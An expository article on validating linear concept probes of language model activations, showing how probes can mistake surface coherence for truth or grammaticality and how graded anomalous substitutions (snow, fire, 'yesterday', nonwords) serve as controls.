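# Semantically anomalous inputs as controls for validating concept probes

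## How a concept probe can mistake coherence for the concept

A concept probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers a language model computes while processing a text to predict a property of that text, or concept, such as whether a statement is true, whether a sentence is grammatical, or whether a noun is the subject of its verb. Researchers use probes to find out what information a model carries, and some hope to use them as lie detectors. But a probe can do well on its test set for the wrong reason. True sentences and grammatical sentences also tend to be ordinary, made of familiar words that fit together, so a probe that has only learned to detect ordinariness will get many of the labels right. Semantically anomalous inputs, which are grammatical sentences that don't make ordinary sense, can catch this error.

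### From a sentence to a score

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector for every token, which is a list of several thousand numbers in a mid-sized model. These vectors are called hidden activations because they sit between the input text and the output, which is a prediction of the next token. In most current models, each layer adds its contribution to a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, and researchers usually probe this vector.

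A sentence yields many such vectors, so the researcher has to choose. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used the vector at the closing full stop in layer 13 of Meta's LLaMA-13B, a choice based on intervention experiments. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, also used the final punctuation mark, but in the last layer. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, averaged the vectors for all the tokens in the text.

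Training a probe requires a labelling function, which is a rule that assigns each input its value of the concept, in the simplest case 1 or 0 (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). The researcher runs the labelled sentences through the model, stores one activation vector x for each, and fits a classifier to the pairs of vectors and labels, leaving the language model unchanged. A linear probe computes a score, s = w·x + b, by multiplying each entry of x by a weight and adding up the results and, optionally, a constant b. It predicts that the concept is present when s exceeds a threshold. The weight vector w is a direction in activation space, and s measures how far x lies along it.

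To test the probe, researchers hold some of the labelled sentences back from training. Marks and Tegmark, for instance, trained on 80% of a dataset and tested on the other 20%. Accuracy is the share of held-out sentences that the probe places on the correct side of the threshold. The other common measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 means that every positive scores higher than every negative. From high accuracy on held-out examples, researchers usually infer that the activations encode the property, an inference Millière (2024) sets out in *Language Models as Models of Language*.

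### The mass-mean probe

One kind of linear probe is simple enough to follow by hand. Let μ1 be the average activation vector of the sentences with label 1, and μ0 the average for label 0. The probe's direction is the difference between them,

θ = μ1 − μ0,

and the score of a new sentence is θ·x. If the researcher first centres the data by subtracting the overall mean, the threshold sits at zero: a positive θ·x means label 1. A logistic function can turn the score into a number between 0 and 1, which leaves the ranking as it was. There is nothing to optimise.

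Marks and Tegmark, who introduced the method under this name, preferred it to logistic regression, the standard way of fitting w, because of how the two handle a second feature. Logistic regression finds the boundary that best separates the training labels, so it tilts its direction away from any feature that interferes with the separation. With the difference of means, a second feature that varies independently of truth contributes equally to μ1 and μ0 and cancels, so θ still points along truth. (For test data from the same source as the training data, they correct the score with the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix, θ·Σ⁻¹x, and match logistic regression's accuracy. On new datasets the plain version generalised slightly better.) The argument is sound, but it depends on independence, and coherence is seldom independent of truth in a set of sentences.

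### Why accuracy cannot identify what a score measures

Call the target concept T, and let N be a nuisance attribute, meaning a property distinct from T that may correlate with it. Both take the value 0 or 1. Klein compares two scores:

s1 = T

s2 = T + αN, with 0 < α < 1.

Let T be truth, N coherence, and α = 0.8. Under s2, a false sentence scores 0 if incoherent and 0.8 if coherent, while a true sentence scores 1 if incoherent and 1.8 if coherent. Every true sentence still outranks every false one, so s2 has an AUROC of 1, the same as s1, and a threshold of 0.9 also gives it perfect accuracy. But rewriting a true, coherent sentence to be incoherent while keeping it true lowers s2 from 1.8 to 1, most of the way to the 0.8 of a coherent falsehood, and leaves s1 unchanged.

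The restriction on α simplifies the example. In practice, the contamination can be much worse and still barely lower AUROC. Suppose that 90% of the true sentences in the test set are coherent and 90% of the false ones are incoherent. With α = 1.5, coherence outweighs truth in the score, but the score misorders only pairs of an incoherent true sentence and a coherent false one. These make up 1% of all true-false pairs, so AUROC is 0.99. A score based only on coherence, s = N, reaches 0.90.

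A mass-mean probe trained on data with this shape produces s2. Suppose the model's activations are x = Tu + Nv plus noise, where u and v are perpendicular unit vectors for truth and coherence. The average true sentence is then at u + 0.9v and the average false one at 0.1v. The probe's direction is the difference between them, θ = u + 0.8v, so a sentence's score, ignoring noise, is T + 0.8N. If half of each class were coherent, the v terms would cancel and leave s1. Klein found a similar dependence on the nuisance in a simulation of the same setup, where editing the nuisance moved the score by about 0.75 of the gap between the classes.

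Even with balanced data, a probe with θ = u picks up some coherence if u and v are not perpendicular, because its score is then T + (u·v)N.

### Where the correlation comes from

Datasets of true and false statements often correlate truth with coherence because of how people make them. A common method is to turn a fact into a false statement by swapping one element. Marks and Tegmark's dataset on world cities, for example, contains the false statement "The city of Zagreb is in Japan." The swap that made it false also paired two names that rarely appear in the same sentence and made the last word unexpected. In ordinary prose, the problem is more diffuse. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) lists stylistic cues, topic and corpus frequency among the confounds of truth in natural text, and uses an artificial world of subjects and attributes in its experiments to avoid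 them.

The link is even closer for grammar, because writers mostly produce grammatical sentences and a language model learns to predict what writers produce. All 25 models that Li and Kim examined give grammatical sentences a higher average probability than their ungrammatical counterparts. Some linguists therefore doubt that a model's probabilities can reveal any knowledge of grammar. The same doubt applies to a probe trained on sentences that differ in both grammaticality and probability.

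The correlation between likelihood and truth depends on the dataset, and it can change size or even sign. "Zagreb is not in Japan" is true, but people are unlikely to write it. In Marks and Tegmark's negated statements, likelihood is negatively correlated with truth, and a probe they had trained only to tell likely from unlikely text did poorly there, although it beat chance on some of the other truth datasets. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares several published linear probes and finds that they differ most in the composition of their training data. One is derived from a single pair of answers, yes and no, to the question of whether the model is a helpful AI, so its direction could reflect any of the many properties that differ between the two answers.

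People who build truth probes know about the problem. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) lists as a limitation that its probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. The subtitle of *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) makes a stronger claim, attributing truthfulness representations to superficial resemblance.

### The parts of surface coherence

Surface coherence, or how normal a sentence looks, includes several properties, and a sentence can have some of them without the others.

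| Sentence | What differs from "The nurse bought a lamp" |
|---|---|
| The nurse bought a lamp on Tuesday. | String probability: a longer string is usually less probable, though nothing about it is odd |
| The nurse bought a volcano. | Plausibility: the event is hard to credit, though the sentence is easy to understand |
| The nurse bought a credenza. | Word familiarity: a rarer noun for an unremarkable purchase |
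| The lamp bought a nurse. | Selectional fit: the verb requires an animate buyer |
| The nurse buy a lamp. | Grammaticality: the verb does not agree, though the message is clear |

String probability differs from the other properties because all of them affect it. A model assigns each word a probability given the words before it. The negative logarithm of that probability is the word's surprisal, and the surprisals of a sentence add up to the negative logarithm of its total probability. A rare noun, an implausible event, a subject that doesn't suit its verb and a grammatical error each tend to raise the total. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) separates the probability of the message from the contribution of grammar and points out that the message can outweigh the grammar. For example, "He went to the store" should be more probable than "Cordelia went to the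 store", though both are grammatical.

The line between implausibility and a selectional violation is blurry (in a fairy tale, a lamp may go shopping). Grammaticality is a nuisance variable for a truth probe, but it is the target for a grammar probe, which makes everything else in the table a nuisance variable. Li and Kim add acceptability, people's judgement of how good a sentence sounds, which reflects grammar and many other factors. Controlling for one of these factors doesn't control for the rest. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) reports only a moderate correlation between a grammar probe's scores and string probability. This is evidence that the probe doesn't simply measure string probability, but it could still be measuring plausibility or selectional fit.

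### What measurement theory asks for

Psychologists faced this problem with personality tests, where no one can look up the true value of the trait. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, asked which constructs account for the variance in a test's scores. Their example is a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition, and near-zero correlations with social class and vocational aims would help rule out ambition. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, required this kind of evidence, called discriminant evidence. Under their requirement, a test can fail because it correlates too highly with tests it was meant to differ from. In their classic example, a sense-of-humour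 subtest of social intelligence correlated 0.48 with a comprehension subtest of mental alertness, but only about 0.30 with the other two social intelligence subtests.

Some correlation is legitimate when the constructs are related, as Jacobs and Wallach note in *Measurement and Fairness* (2019). In the example above, where 90% of truths are coherent and 90% of falsehoods are not, even s1, a valid score, correlates 0.8 with coherence. The overall correlation therefore cannot show that a probe is faulty. Klein's version of the requirement, that the score should not depend on the nuisance once the target is held fixed, is more useful here. How much dependence is too much remains a matter of judgement. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) likewise criticises a standard psychological method for lacking a principled cut-off.

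### Why control tasks do not catch the error

Probing research already has a well-known control, described in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019). Hewitt and Liang worried that a probe might learn a task from its training labels even if the activations contained nothing relevant. Their probes predicted parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. For the control, they randomly assigned each word type in the vocabulary one of the same 45 part-of-speech tags, so "lamp" might be tagged as a past-tense verb wherever it occurred. A probe can succeed at this task only by identifying each word and memorising its arbitrary tag. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

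A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity (the difference between the two) of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored about the same on real tags, 97.3%, but it also reached 92.8% on random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Much of the network's accuracy on real tags could therefore have come from memorization.

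Two papers raise problems with the method. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel et al., 2020) observes that a look-up table with no learned parameters would solve the control task for every word it had seen. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy fell substantially on a model with random weights, which means it depends on the activations as well as the probe's capacity.

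Random-label controls can't distinguish a truth probe from a coherence probe, because random labels are unrelated to both properties. If we assign random truth values to the sentences used for s1 and s2, any probe trained on those labels will get about 50% on new sentences, since the labels have no pattern that generalises. Both s1 and s2 get 100% on the real labels, so both have a selectivity of 50 points. The contaminated score does as well as the clean one because it relies on coherence, which is encoded in the activations, rather than on memorised labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity to indicate that the representation encodes the target property, but this inference is unreliable when another encoded property correlates with the target. Li and Kim use a similar control at the sentence level, comparing each probe with a null probe fitted to shuffled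 labels, but they still ran separate experiments on string probability and acceptability.

### Breaking the correlation on purpose

More test sentences from the same source will not help, as the arithmetic above shows. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for probes that might track the answer prescribed by the model's instructions, rather than coherence, instead of truth. In-distribution validation does not resolve the ambiguity, and resolving it requires cases where the prescribed answer and the true answer differ.

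An anomalous input can change a sentence's coherence while keeping the concept fixed. The researcher takes a sentence with a known value of the concept and replaces one argument, a phrase that the verb takes as a participant, with something that does not belong there. For example, if the probe is meant to detect whether a noun is the grammatical subject, the researcher can change "The nurse bought a lamp" to "The theorem bought a lamp". "Theorem" is still the subject, but the sentence no longer makes sense. A score that behaves like s1 stays the same, and one that behaves like s2 falls by α. If the probe had learned only coherence, its score would drop to the level it gives nouns that are not subjects.

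All of this assumes that the edit does not change the concept. That is easy to arrange for a grammatical role but harder for truth, because it is not obvious whether a statement that a theorem bought something is false or has no truth value.

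## The substitutions, from unusual to masked arguments

To avoid the problem with the theorem that bought a lamp, a researcher can start with a concept for which a single word determines the label. If a probe should detect whether a sentence reports cooling, for example, the verb is enough to label "Someone chilled a drink using ice" as cooling. "Someone heated a drink using ice" reports heating, however odd the method. A researcher can therefore put almost anything into the instrument slot, the phrase after "using", and still know the label.

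A probe trained to distinguish heating sentences from cooling ones could easily learn to detect coherence instead. If a researcher makes the heating sentences by swapping the verb in the cooling ones, every cooling sentence in the training set makes sense and every heating sentence is strange.

### One frame, seven instruments

The substitution scale is the ordered set of replacements for one argument. The table below shows it for the frame "Someone chilled a drink using …". The last column gives the truth value of a related general claim, which matters if the probe is meant to detect truth.

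| Kind | Instrument | What it keeps | What it destroys | "X can chill a drink" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ice | Everything | Nothing | True |
| Unusual | snow | Syntax, physical possibility | Typicality | True |
| Impossible | fire | Syntax, a familiar concrete noun | Physical possibility | False |
| Contradictory | a square circle | Familiar words, a well-formed phrase | The possibility of any such object | False |
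| Category error | yesterday | A familiar word | The fit between verb and instrument | Disputed |
| Nonword | drask | Syntax, English-looking spelling | Meaning and familiarity | Undefined |
| Masked | a mask, or "something" | The rest of the sentence | The identity of the instrument | Undefined for a mask, true for "something" |

The label for cooling is the same in all seven rows because the verb doesn't change, and only changing the verb would reverse it. A truth probe is harder to test this way. Replacing "ice" with "fire" makes the general claim false, so the probe's score should fall, and the researcher can't tell from the fall whether the probe was tracking truth or coherence.

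The first three kinds of instrument, chosen from ordinary knowledge of events, are a typical means, a workable but rare one, and one that physics rules out. The third kind needs care because a flame, for example, can cool a drink in a propane refrigerator. The writer makes a contradictory instrument by joining a noun to an adjective that excludes it, which keeps the contradiction within the instrument and doesn't affect the verb. "Someone chilled a drink by heating it" doesn't belong in the test because it describes both cooling and heating, so its label for the concept is undefined.

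A category error uses a familiar word that names the wrong kind of thing. "Yesterday", for example, has a definite meaning, but nobody can pick it up and use it. The last two kinds of substitution remove the argument's content. A nonword is a pronounceable string with no meaning, and a mask hides the word.

### Probable, improbable, impossible, inconceivable

The words ice, snow, fire and yesterday come from Hu, Sosa and Ullman's *Shades of Zero* (2025), a study of whether people and language models distinguish impossible events from inconceivable ones. They call an event probable if it is typical, improbable if it is unconventional but breaks no physical law, and impossible if it breaks one. The description of an inconceivable event has an abstract noun where the action requires a physical thing, so the event could not happen in any possible world.

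They wrote 70 items by hand. Each item has one opening, such as "baking a cake inside", and four endings, one per category: "an oven", "an airfryer", "a freezer", "a sigh". For the models, they added a fifth ending that broke the grammar, as in "chilling a drink using onto". The substituted words come last because the models read from left to right.

In the first experiment, 149 people sorted the events into probable, improbable, impossible and nonsense. In the second, another 50 rated how likely each event was on a slider from 0 to 100.

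| Category | Answers that matched it | Most common other answer | Mean likelihood rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | 96% | | 92.2 |
| Improbable | 55% | Probable, 36% | 45.6 |
| Impossible | 63% | Nonsense, 24% | 5.0 |
| Inconceivable | 83% | Impossible, 16% | 4.2 |

People mostly sorted events into the intended categories, but more than a third of their answers on impossible events didn't match the intended category. Researchers who use these items for a probe should keep the ones people agree on. The likelihood ratings for impossible and inconceivable events were statistically indistinguishable, so people sort events into different categories even when they consider them equally unlikely.

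Hu and colleagues measured the models' surprisal for each ending given its opening, averaged over the ending's tokens. In all five neural models, from the smallest GPT-2 to Llama-3 70B, mean surprisal rose from probable to improbable to impossible to inconceivable endings, and was highest for ungrammatical ones. A baseline that only counts word sequences in a corpus of 2.6 trillion tokens separated none of the four main categories. Word frequency doesn't explain the result either, because the inconceivable endings used more common words than the possible ones, which should have made them less surprising.

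The categories separated at different points in training. Across ten checkpoints of OLMo-7B, the ungrammatical endings separated from the rest first, then the impossible from the inconceivable, and then the improbable from the impossible. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, later looked for directions in activation space that separate the same four categories.

### What a verb demands of its arguments

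Linguists use selectional restrictions, the requirements a verb places on its arguments, to explain why "yesterday" doesn't fit. In Noam Chomsky's 1965 version, every noun carries features. "Boy" is +animate and −abstract, while "sincerity" is −animate and +abstract. The verb "admire" requires a +animate subject, so the theory accepts "The boy admires sincerity" and rejects "Sincerity admires the boy".

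If "chill" requires a concrete (−abstract) instrument, then ice, snow and fire all meet the requirement and "yesterday" does not. Fire is anomalous only because it physically can't chill things. Some cases are harder to classify. *Shades of Zero* includes washing your hair with a rainbow among its impossible events, which might violate either a fact about the world or a requirement of the verb "wash" that the thing you wash with be liquid.

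Whether a violated restriction makes a sentence ungrammatical is an old dispute, and the answer determines the labels for a grammar probe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes* recounts its history. In 1957 Chomsky held that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" was grammatical but meaningless. Jerrold Katz and Jerry Fodor took the same view in their 1963 semantic theory, and they counted the ability to recognise such sentences as part of knowing a language. By 1965 Chomsky classed them as ungrammatical. If his later view is right, putting "yesterday" into the frame changes the grammaticality label, which a test of a grammar probe needs to hold fixed.

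There are good reasons to think he was wrong. Hebrew has one verb for picking grapes and another for putting on socks, so the theory would need a grammatical feature for being a grape and one for being a sock. Category mistakes can also appear in reported speech. "John said that the number two is green" is fine, whereas "John said that rides boy the on" is not. Most linguists now seem to regard category mistakes as grammatical but meaningless, which makes them usable with a grammar probe.

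It is less clear what truth label an anomalous sentence should get. Some philosophers hold that "The number two is blue" is meaningless. Others say that it has a meaning but expresses no proposition, or that it expresses one that is neither true nor false. W. V. Quine dismissed the charge of meaninglessness as "just a spontaneous revulsion against silly sentences". A researcher who scores "Yesterday can chill a drink" as false takes a side in this dispute, so it is safer to mark the label as undefined.

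### Why the scale is not a single dimension

The later kinds of instrument differ from the earlier ones in more than degree, so numbering the seven from 1 to 7 and plotting the probe's score against the number would be misleading.

Negating the sentences shows some of the differences between the substitutions. "You can't chill a drink using fire" is true and unremarkable. "Nobody owns a square circle" is necessarily true. "You can't chill a drink using yesterday" is nearly as odd as the sentence it denies, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same observation about "The number two isn't blue". With "drask", we can't tell whether the negation is true.

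The substitutions also differ in what it would take for the sentence to make sense. With snow, it already does. Fire would work in a world with other physical laws, or in a propane refrigerator. "Yesterday" needs a new reading, for example as the name of a brand of cooler, and "drask" needs a definition. A masked sentence needs only the missing word, and the rest of it may be perfectly ordinary. No change in the world would make the square circle possible, because the meanings of the two words contradict each other.

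Hu and colleagues' surprisal results in *Shades of Zero* are the best evidence on the other side, because surprisal alone was enough to order four of the kinds. This shows that the categories differ in average predictability, but they may differ in other ways too. The paper leaves open whether the inconceivable differs from the impossible in degree or in kind. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) reached the conclusion in its title by testing surprisal on more varied material, comparing 50 grammatical sentences with rarer, ungrammatical, pragmatically odd and semantically odd counterparts in eight models. Nonwords and masks would be even harder to place on a surprisal scale. A nonword is surprising after any verb because its letters are unfamiliar, and the mask "something" may well be less surprising than "snow" although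 it is less specific.

A researcher should therefore report the probe's score for each kind of substitution separately, because an average would hide differences between them. If the score falls for nonwords but holds steady for category errors, the probe responds to unfamiliar strings.

How anomalous a sentence is also depends on the reader and the context they have in mind. Olsen and Padó (2026), in *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts*, took 200 sentences from five datasets of implausible, impossible or nonsensical text and asked crowd workers to rate how much sense each one made from 1 to 7. The workers judged 45.5% of them to be purely nonsensical. When they also saw a short context written by a language model, the figure fell to 24.5%. The rating for "The thunderstorm runs the portrait" rose from 1 to 6 after a model described lightning that made the figures in a painting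 seem to run. In one of the datasets, over a third of the supposedly impossible sentences, including "An entangled mammal plays", got the top score from both raters with no context at all.

A new test set needs its own ratings, because a sentence that its author meant to be anomalous may not be. Two raters per sentence are too few, since the agreement between the pairs of raters in this study was very weak (a rank correlation of 0.16).

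A model may also take an anomaly as a sign that a word has a new meaning. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) told models that one word now stood for another and then showed them sentences such as "The letter eats crumbs", in which "letter" takes the place of "mouse". An odd usage that supported a different mapping could substantially alter or even override the instructed interpretation. In a probing experiment, it is therefore best to run each sentence through the model on its own, because a model that has read ten sentences in which people chill drinks with fire may give "fire" a different meaning.

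### Making nonwords

A good nonword looks like a word of the language, and a simple way to get one is to imitate the letter patterns of real words. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, did this to invent cities, countries, medicines, diseases and nouns that no model could know anything about. Their method, a Markov chain, cuts each word in a list into overlapping groups of letters. In groups of two, "ability" becomes [start]a, ab, bi, il, li, it, ty, y[end]. The program then counts how often each group follows each other group and turns the counts into probabilities:

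T(j | i) = count(i → j) / Σₓ count(i → x),

where the sum runs over every group x that ever follows i.

Suppose the list contains only "ice", "mice", "rice" and "icon". The group "ic" occurs four times. "Ce" follows it three times and "co" once, so T(ce | ic) = 0.75 and T(co | ic) = 0.25. To make a word, the program picks a first group and keeps drawing the next one until it reaches an end marker. It might start with "m", continue to "mi" and "ic", draw the less likely "co", and finish with "micon". It might also produce "mice".

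The output therefore needs screening. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad generated 500 city names using groups of three letters. A geographical database already listed 190 of them, some as alternative names. A web search then found real cities whose names differed by a letter or two from another 91. This left 219 names for statements such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate."

Psycholinguists usually want a stricter kind of nonword that matches a particular real word. Keuleers and Brysbaert's *Wuggy* (2010) presents a program that takes a template word and finds strings with the same structure within each syllable and similar transition frequencies. According to Wuggy's documentation, older lists combined legal parts of syllables, such as the "b" of "bat" and a legal ending. Researchers can also use a ready-made collection. Keuleers and Brysbaert cite the ARC nonword database of Kathleen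 Rastle, Jonathan Harrington and Max Coltheart (2002), which holds 358,534 items.

None of these methods accounts for how a language model's tokenizer splits text into tokens. The tokenizer typically keeps a common word such as "ice" as one token but breaks an unfamiliar string into several. This matters most for a probe that averages the vectors of all the tokens. If each word and the full stop in "Someone chilled a drink using ice." is one token, the instrument contributes 14% of the average. Replacing "ice" with a four-token nonword raises that share to 40%, and the score could change a lot simply because the verb counts for less.

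A probe that reads only the final full stop avoids the dilution, but the full stop is now three positions later. To check for such effects, the researcher can add a rare real word that the tokenizer splits into as many pieces as the nonword. If the score drops equally for both, meaninglessness is not the cause.

Nonwords also carry associations. In Gupta, Mintz and Thomason's *Words that make SENSE* (2026), 281 students chose which of several Wuggy nonwords best fitted a given sense or part of the body. Their choices correlated with predictions from the word vectors of BERT, an older language model, for six of the eleven senses and body parts, and the correlation reached 0.73 for sensations inside the body. The experimenters had picked nonwords with strong predicted associations ("crilollering" for hearing, for instance), so an average nonword probably has weaker ones. Still, a nonword that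 starts like "freeze" and "frost" would be a poor choice for the drink frame. The study excluded any nonword that differed from a dictionary word by a single letter, shared a stem with one or sounded like one, and these filters are worth copying. It also helps to use many nonwords and put each into both the cooling and heating frames.

### Masks and neutral words

BERT and its relatives are trained to fill in blanks, so their vocabulary includes a special mask token that appears millions of times in training, and masking an argument gives them a familiar kind of input. Most current language models are decoder-only, which means they are trained to predict the next token, without mask tokens. If a researcher inserts a mask anyway, the model receives either an untrained embedding or, when the tokenizer has no mask token, a meaningless string of brackets and capital letters. Masking was meant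 to remove content without adding strangeness, but in these models it makes the input stranger than "yesterday" does.

A neutral word is the better substitute. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (Wang, 2026) used neutral words to measure how much a word's usual meaning interferes with a temporary one. When a prompt defines "doctor" as "forest", the association between doctors and hospitals interferes with the new definition. Wang replaced "doctor" with a semantically weak word such as "class" and compared the model's preference for "forest" over "hospital" in the two versions. One neutral word might have quirks of its own, so Wang averaged over several and included word frequency and token count in the statistical analysis. In the worked example, averaging changed the measured interference only slightly, from 8.75 with "class" alone to 8.61 with six neutral words.

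In the drink frame, the obvious neutral word is "something". "Someone chilled a drink using something" is vague but makes complete sense, so it provides a baseline with neither a helpful instrument nor an anomaly. With a verb as flexible as "run", however, a neutral argument can change which concept the sentence expresses. Cao, Holt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Generating event descriptions under syntactic and semantic constraints* that "Someone ran something" could describe a runner in a marathon or the head of a company. "Chilled a drink" avoids this problem because "a drink" makes the meaning of "chilled" clear.

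### "Fire" and other cues

A probe could react to "fire" because the word is associated with heat, whether or not the sentence is coherent. The word may lower a cooling score wherever it appears, just as "ice" may raise it. Such cues are strong enough to affect a model's predictions. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) tested whether models gave a possible sentence a higher probability than an impossible one. They did worse when the word that made the sentence impossible was more closely related in meaning to its context, and also when it was more typical or more frequent.

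One remedy is to vary the association and the anomaly separately. A dataset that Lepori and colleagues used pairs "The scientific research was funded by the microscope", which is nonsensical but fits the topic, with "… by the traveler", which is sensible but doesn't. In the drink example, "a thermometer" is related to temperature but favours neither heating nor cooling, and it can't chill anything. "String" can't either, and it has no link to temperature. If the score falls for fire but doesn't change for string and the thermometer, the probe has picked up a word association.

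Frequency is harder to control. The standard solution is counterbalancing, so that every word appears in every condition. Hu and colleagues could not do this, because no concrete action makes "yesterday" a conceivable instrument. Instead they counted how often each ending occurs in a large corpus and included the count in their regression. Adding a heating frame allows partial counterbalancing. Fire is impossible for chilling and ordinary for heating, and ice is the reverse, so each word serves as its own control. "Yesterday" is still wrong in both frames, but it is equally wrong for both values of the concept.

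The longer phrase "a square circle" needs a counterpart of the same length, such as "a copper coil", which can cool a drink or warm it. The full stop matters too. Hu and colleagues added one to every sentence they gave the neural models because "washing your hair with applause" might otherwise continue "playing on a speaker in the bathroom", which would make it normal.

### Can language models write the sentences?

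Seventy items are few for a probing experiment, and writing them by hand is slow. In *STRIVE*, Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can write such items. Given a verb, a model had to write four sentences that differed only in who performs the action, from clearly plausible to clearly implausible. For "catch", the person catching a soccer ball by hand on the soccer field is a goalie, a referee, a hockey player or a ballerina.

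With a basic prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 produced a fully acceptable set for 16.7% of 60 verbs. Letting it reason before answering raised this to 28.3%, and rounds of feedback from an evaluator raised it to 75.0%. These figures understate how often the sets were plausible, because an acceptable set also needed four people who would look different in a picture, which doesn't matter for probing. On plausibility alone, feedback raised the share of correct sets from 51.7% to 86.7%.

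However, GPT-5.1 was also the evaluator, both giving the feedback and grading the results. When the open model Qwen3-30B graded the same model's output, the share of fully acceptable sets fell with feedback, from 51.7% to 41.7%. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect GPT-5.1's output being fitted to its own grading standards. However, GPT-5.1 agreed with human raters on plausibility as well as they agreed with one another. All the evaluators had difficulty in the middle of the plausibility range. On the somewhat implausible sentences, such as the one about the hockey player, the best evaluator was right only 57% of the time, and people also disagreed most on these.

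For the drink frame, *STRIVE* covers only the upper end of the scale. Its sentences include implausible ones but no contradictions or category errors, and its experiments varied the agent or the object but not the instrument. The choice of slot matters a great deal. With one of the prompting methods, only 3% of model-verb combinations yielded an acceptable set both when the agent varied and when the object did. Cao and colleagues had earlier found that experts wrote more natural and typical sentences than an automatic method based on either a corpus or a language model. Models have improved a lot since then, but it is still sensible to let a model propose many candidates and have people rate the ones near a boundary.

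### What each kind of probe would do

The two frames let us predict how different probes would behave. Let the concept T be 1 for "chilled" and 0 for "heated". Let coherence N take the illustrative values of 1 for a sentence that makes ordinary sense, 0.5 for an unusual one, and 0 for the impossible, the contradictory and the category error. A nonword sentence has coherence n, which is the same in both frames. Its value is unknown because it depends on whether a probe is more sensitive to word familiarity or to a clash with the verb. The mixed probe scores T + 0.8N, like the contaminated truth score of the previous section. Each cell gives the score for "chilled" and then for "heated".

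| Instrument | Concept-tracking probe | Coherence-tracking probe | Mixed probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ice | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1.8 / 0 |
| snow | 1 / 0 | 0.5 / 0 | 1.4 / 0 |
| fire | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0.8 |
| a square circle | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| yesterday | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| drask | 1 / 0 | n / n | 1 + 0.8n / 0.8n |
| something | 1 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 1.8 / 0.8 |

The coherence-tracking probe is easy to detect. It separates the two frames perfectly when the instrument is "ice", reverses them when it is "fire", and can't distinguish them when it is "yesterday" or "something". The mixed probe is harder to detect because a threshold of 0.9 again gives perfect accuracy, and the contamination is visible only in the size of the scores. The gap between the frames is 1.8 for "ice" and 0.2 for "fire", whereas a clean probe has a gap of 1 throughout.

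Comparing the frames also removes the effect of the word "fire", provided it lowers a cooling score by the same amount wherever it occurs. Both scores in its row then fall equally, and the gap between them stays the same. The effect of coherence doesn't cancel, because fire makes sense in only one of the frames. But the gap isn't enough by itself, since the mixed probe's gap for "yesterday" is exactly 1, the same as a clean probe's. The contamination appears only in the comparison with "something", where both of the mixed probe's scores for "yesterday" are 0.8 higher.

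No published study appears to have tested a single probe across the whole scale. For grammar, *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* comes closest. Its probes, fitted to plausible sentences, lost an average of 1.06 percentage points of accuracy on implausible ones. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* also tested a grammar probe on plausible and implausible sentences, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested truth probes on their invented names. Each study covers only part of the scale, with its own concept and models, so together they don't show how one probe's score changes from "snow" to "yesterday".

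## What anomalous sentences do to human readers

Psychologists began using anomalous sentences in the early 1960s to study hearing. Someone who catches only some of the sounds in a sentence can often guess the rest from its meaning, so a good score on a listening test may reflect guessing rather than hearing. Meaning helps much less when a sentence is grammatical but its words don't belong together. Similarly, a concept probe may score well by detecting coherence rather than the concept. The experiments on people show several ways anomalous sentences can mislead when used as a control.

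### Hearing words without help from meaning

In 1963, George Miller and Stephen Isard asked people to repeat normal sentences, grammatical sentences that made no sense, and strings of words in no grammatical order. They built the nonsensical sentences by recombining words from normal sentences with the same structure. People repeated the normal sentences most accurately, the nonsensical sentences less accurately, and the ungrammatical strings least accurately. So grammar alone helps a listener, and meaning helps further. Grammar helps with nonwords too. According to an early survey, *Psycholinguistics*, "pirots karolise elatically" is easier to deal with than "pirot, karol, elat".

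Those ungrammatical strings lacked both order and sense, so they couldn't show what happens when only the order is wrong. *A comparison of ordinary, anomalous and scrambled word strings* (1968) added that condition by scrambling ordinary sentences as well as anomalous ones. A scrambled ordinary sentence may still contain "bread" and "butter", but it no longer describes anything. This condition can be used to test whether a probe responds to related words or to a sensible sentence.

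*The contribution of semantics to the sentence superiority effect* used an even closer match. French readers saw four words at once, such as "son amie danse bien" (her friend dances well) or "votre sac boit gros" (your bag drinks big), and had to report one of them. The baseline for "sac" was the same word in the same position in a scrambled version, "boit sac votre gros", so its length and frequency could not affect the comparison. Readers did better with both kinds of grammatical sequence than with scrambled ones, and the advantage was larger when the sentence made sense.

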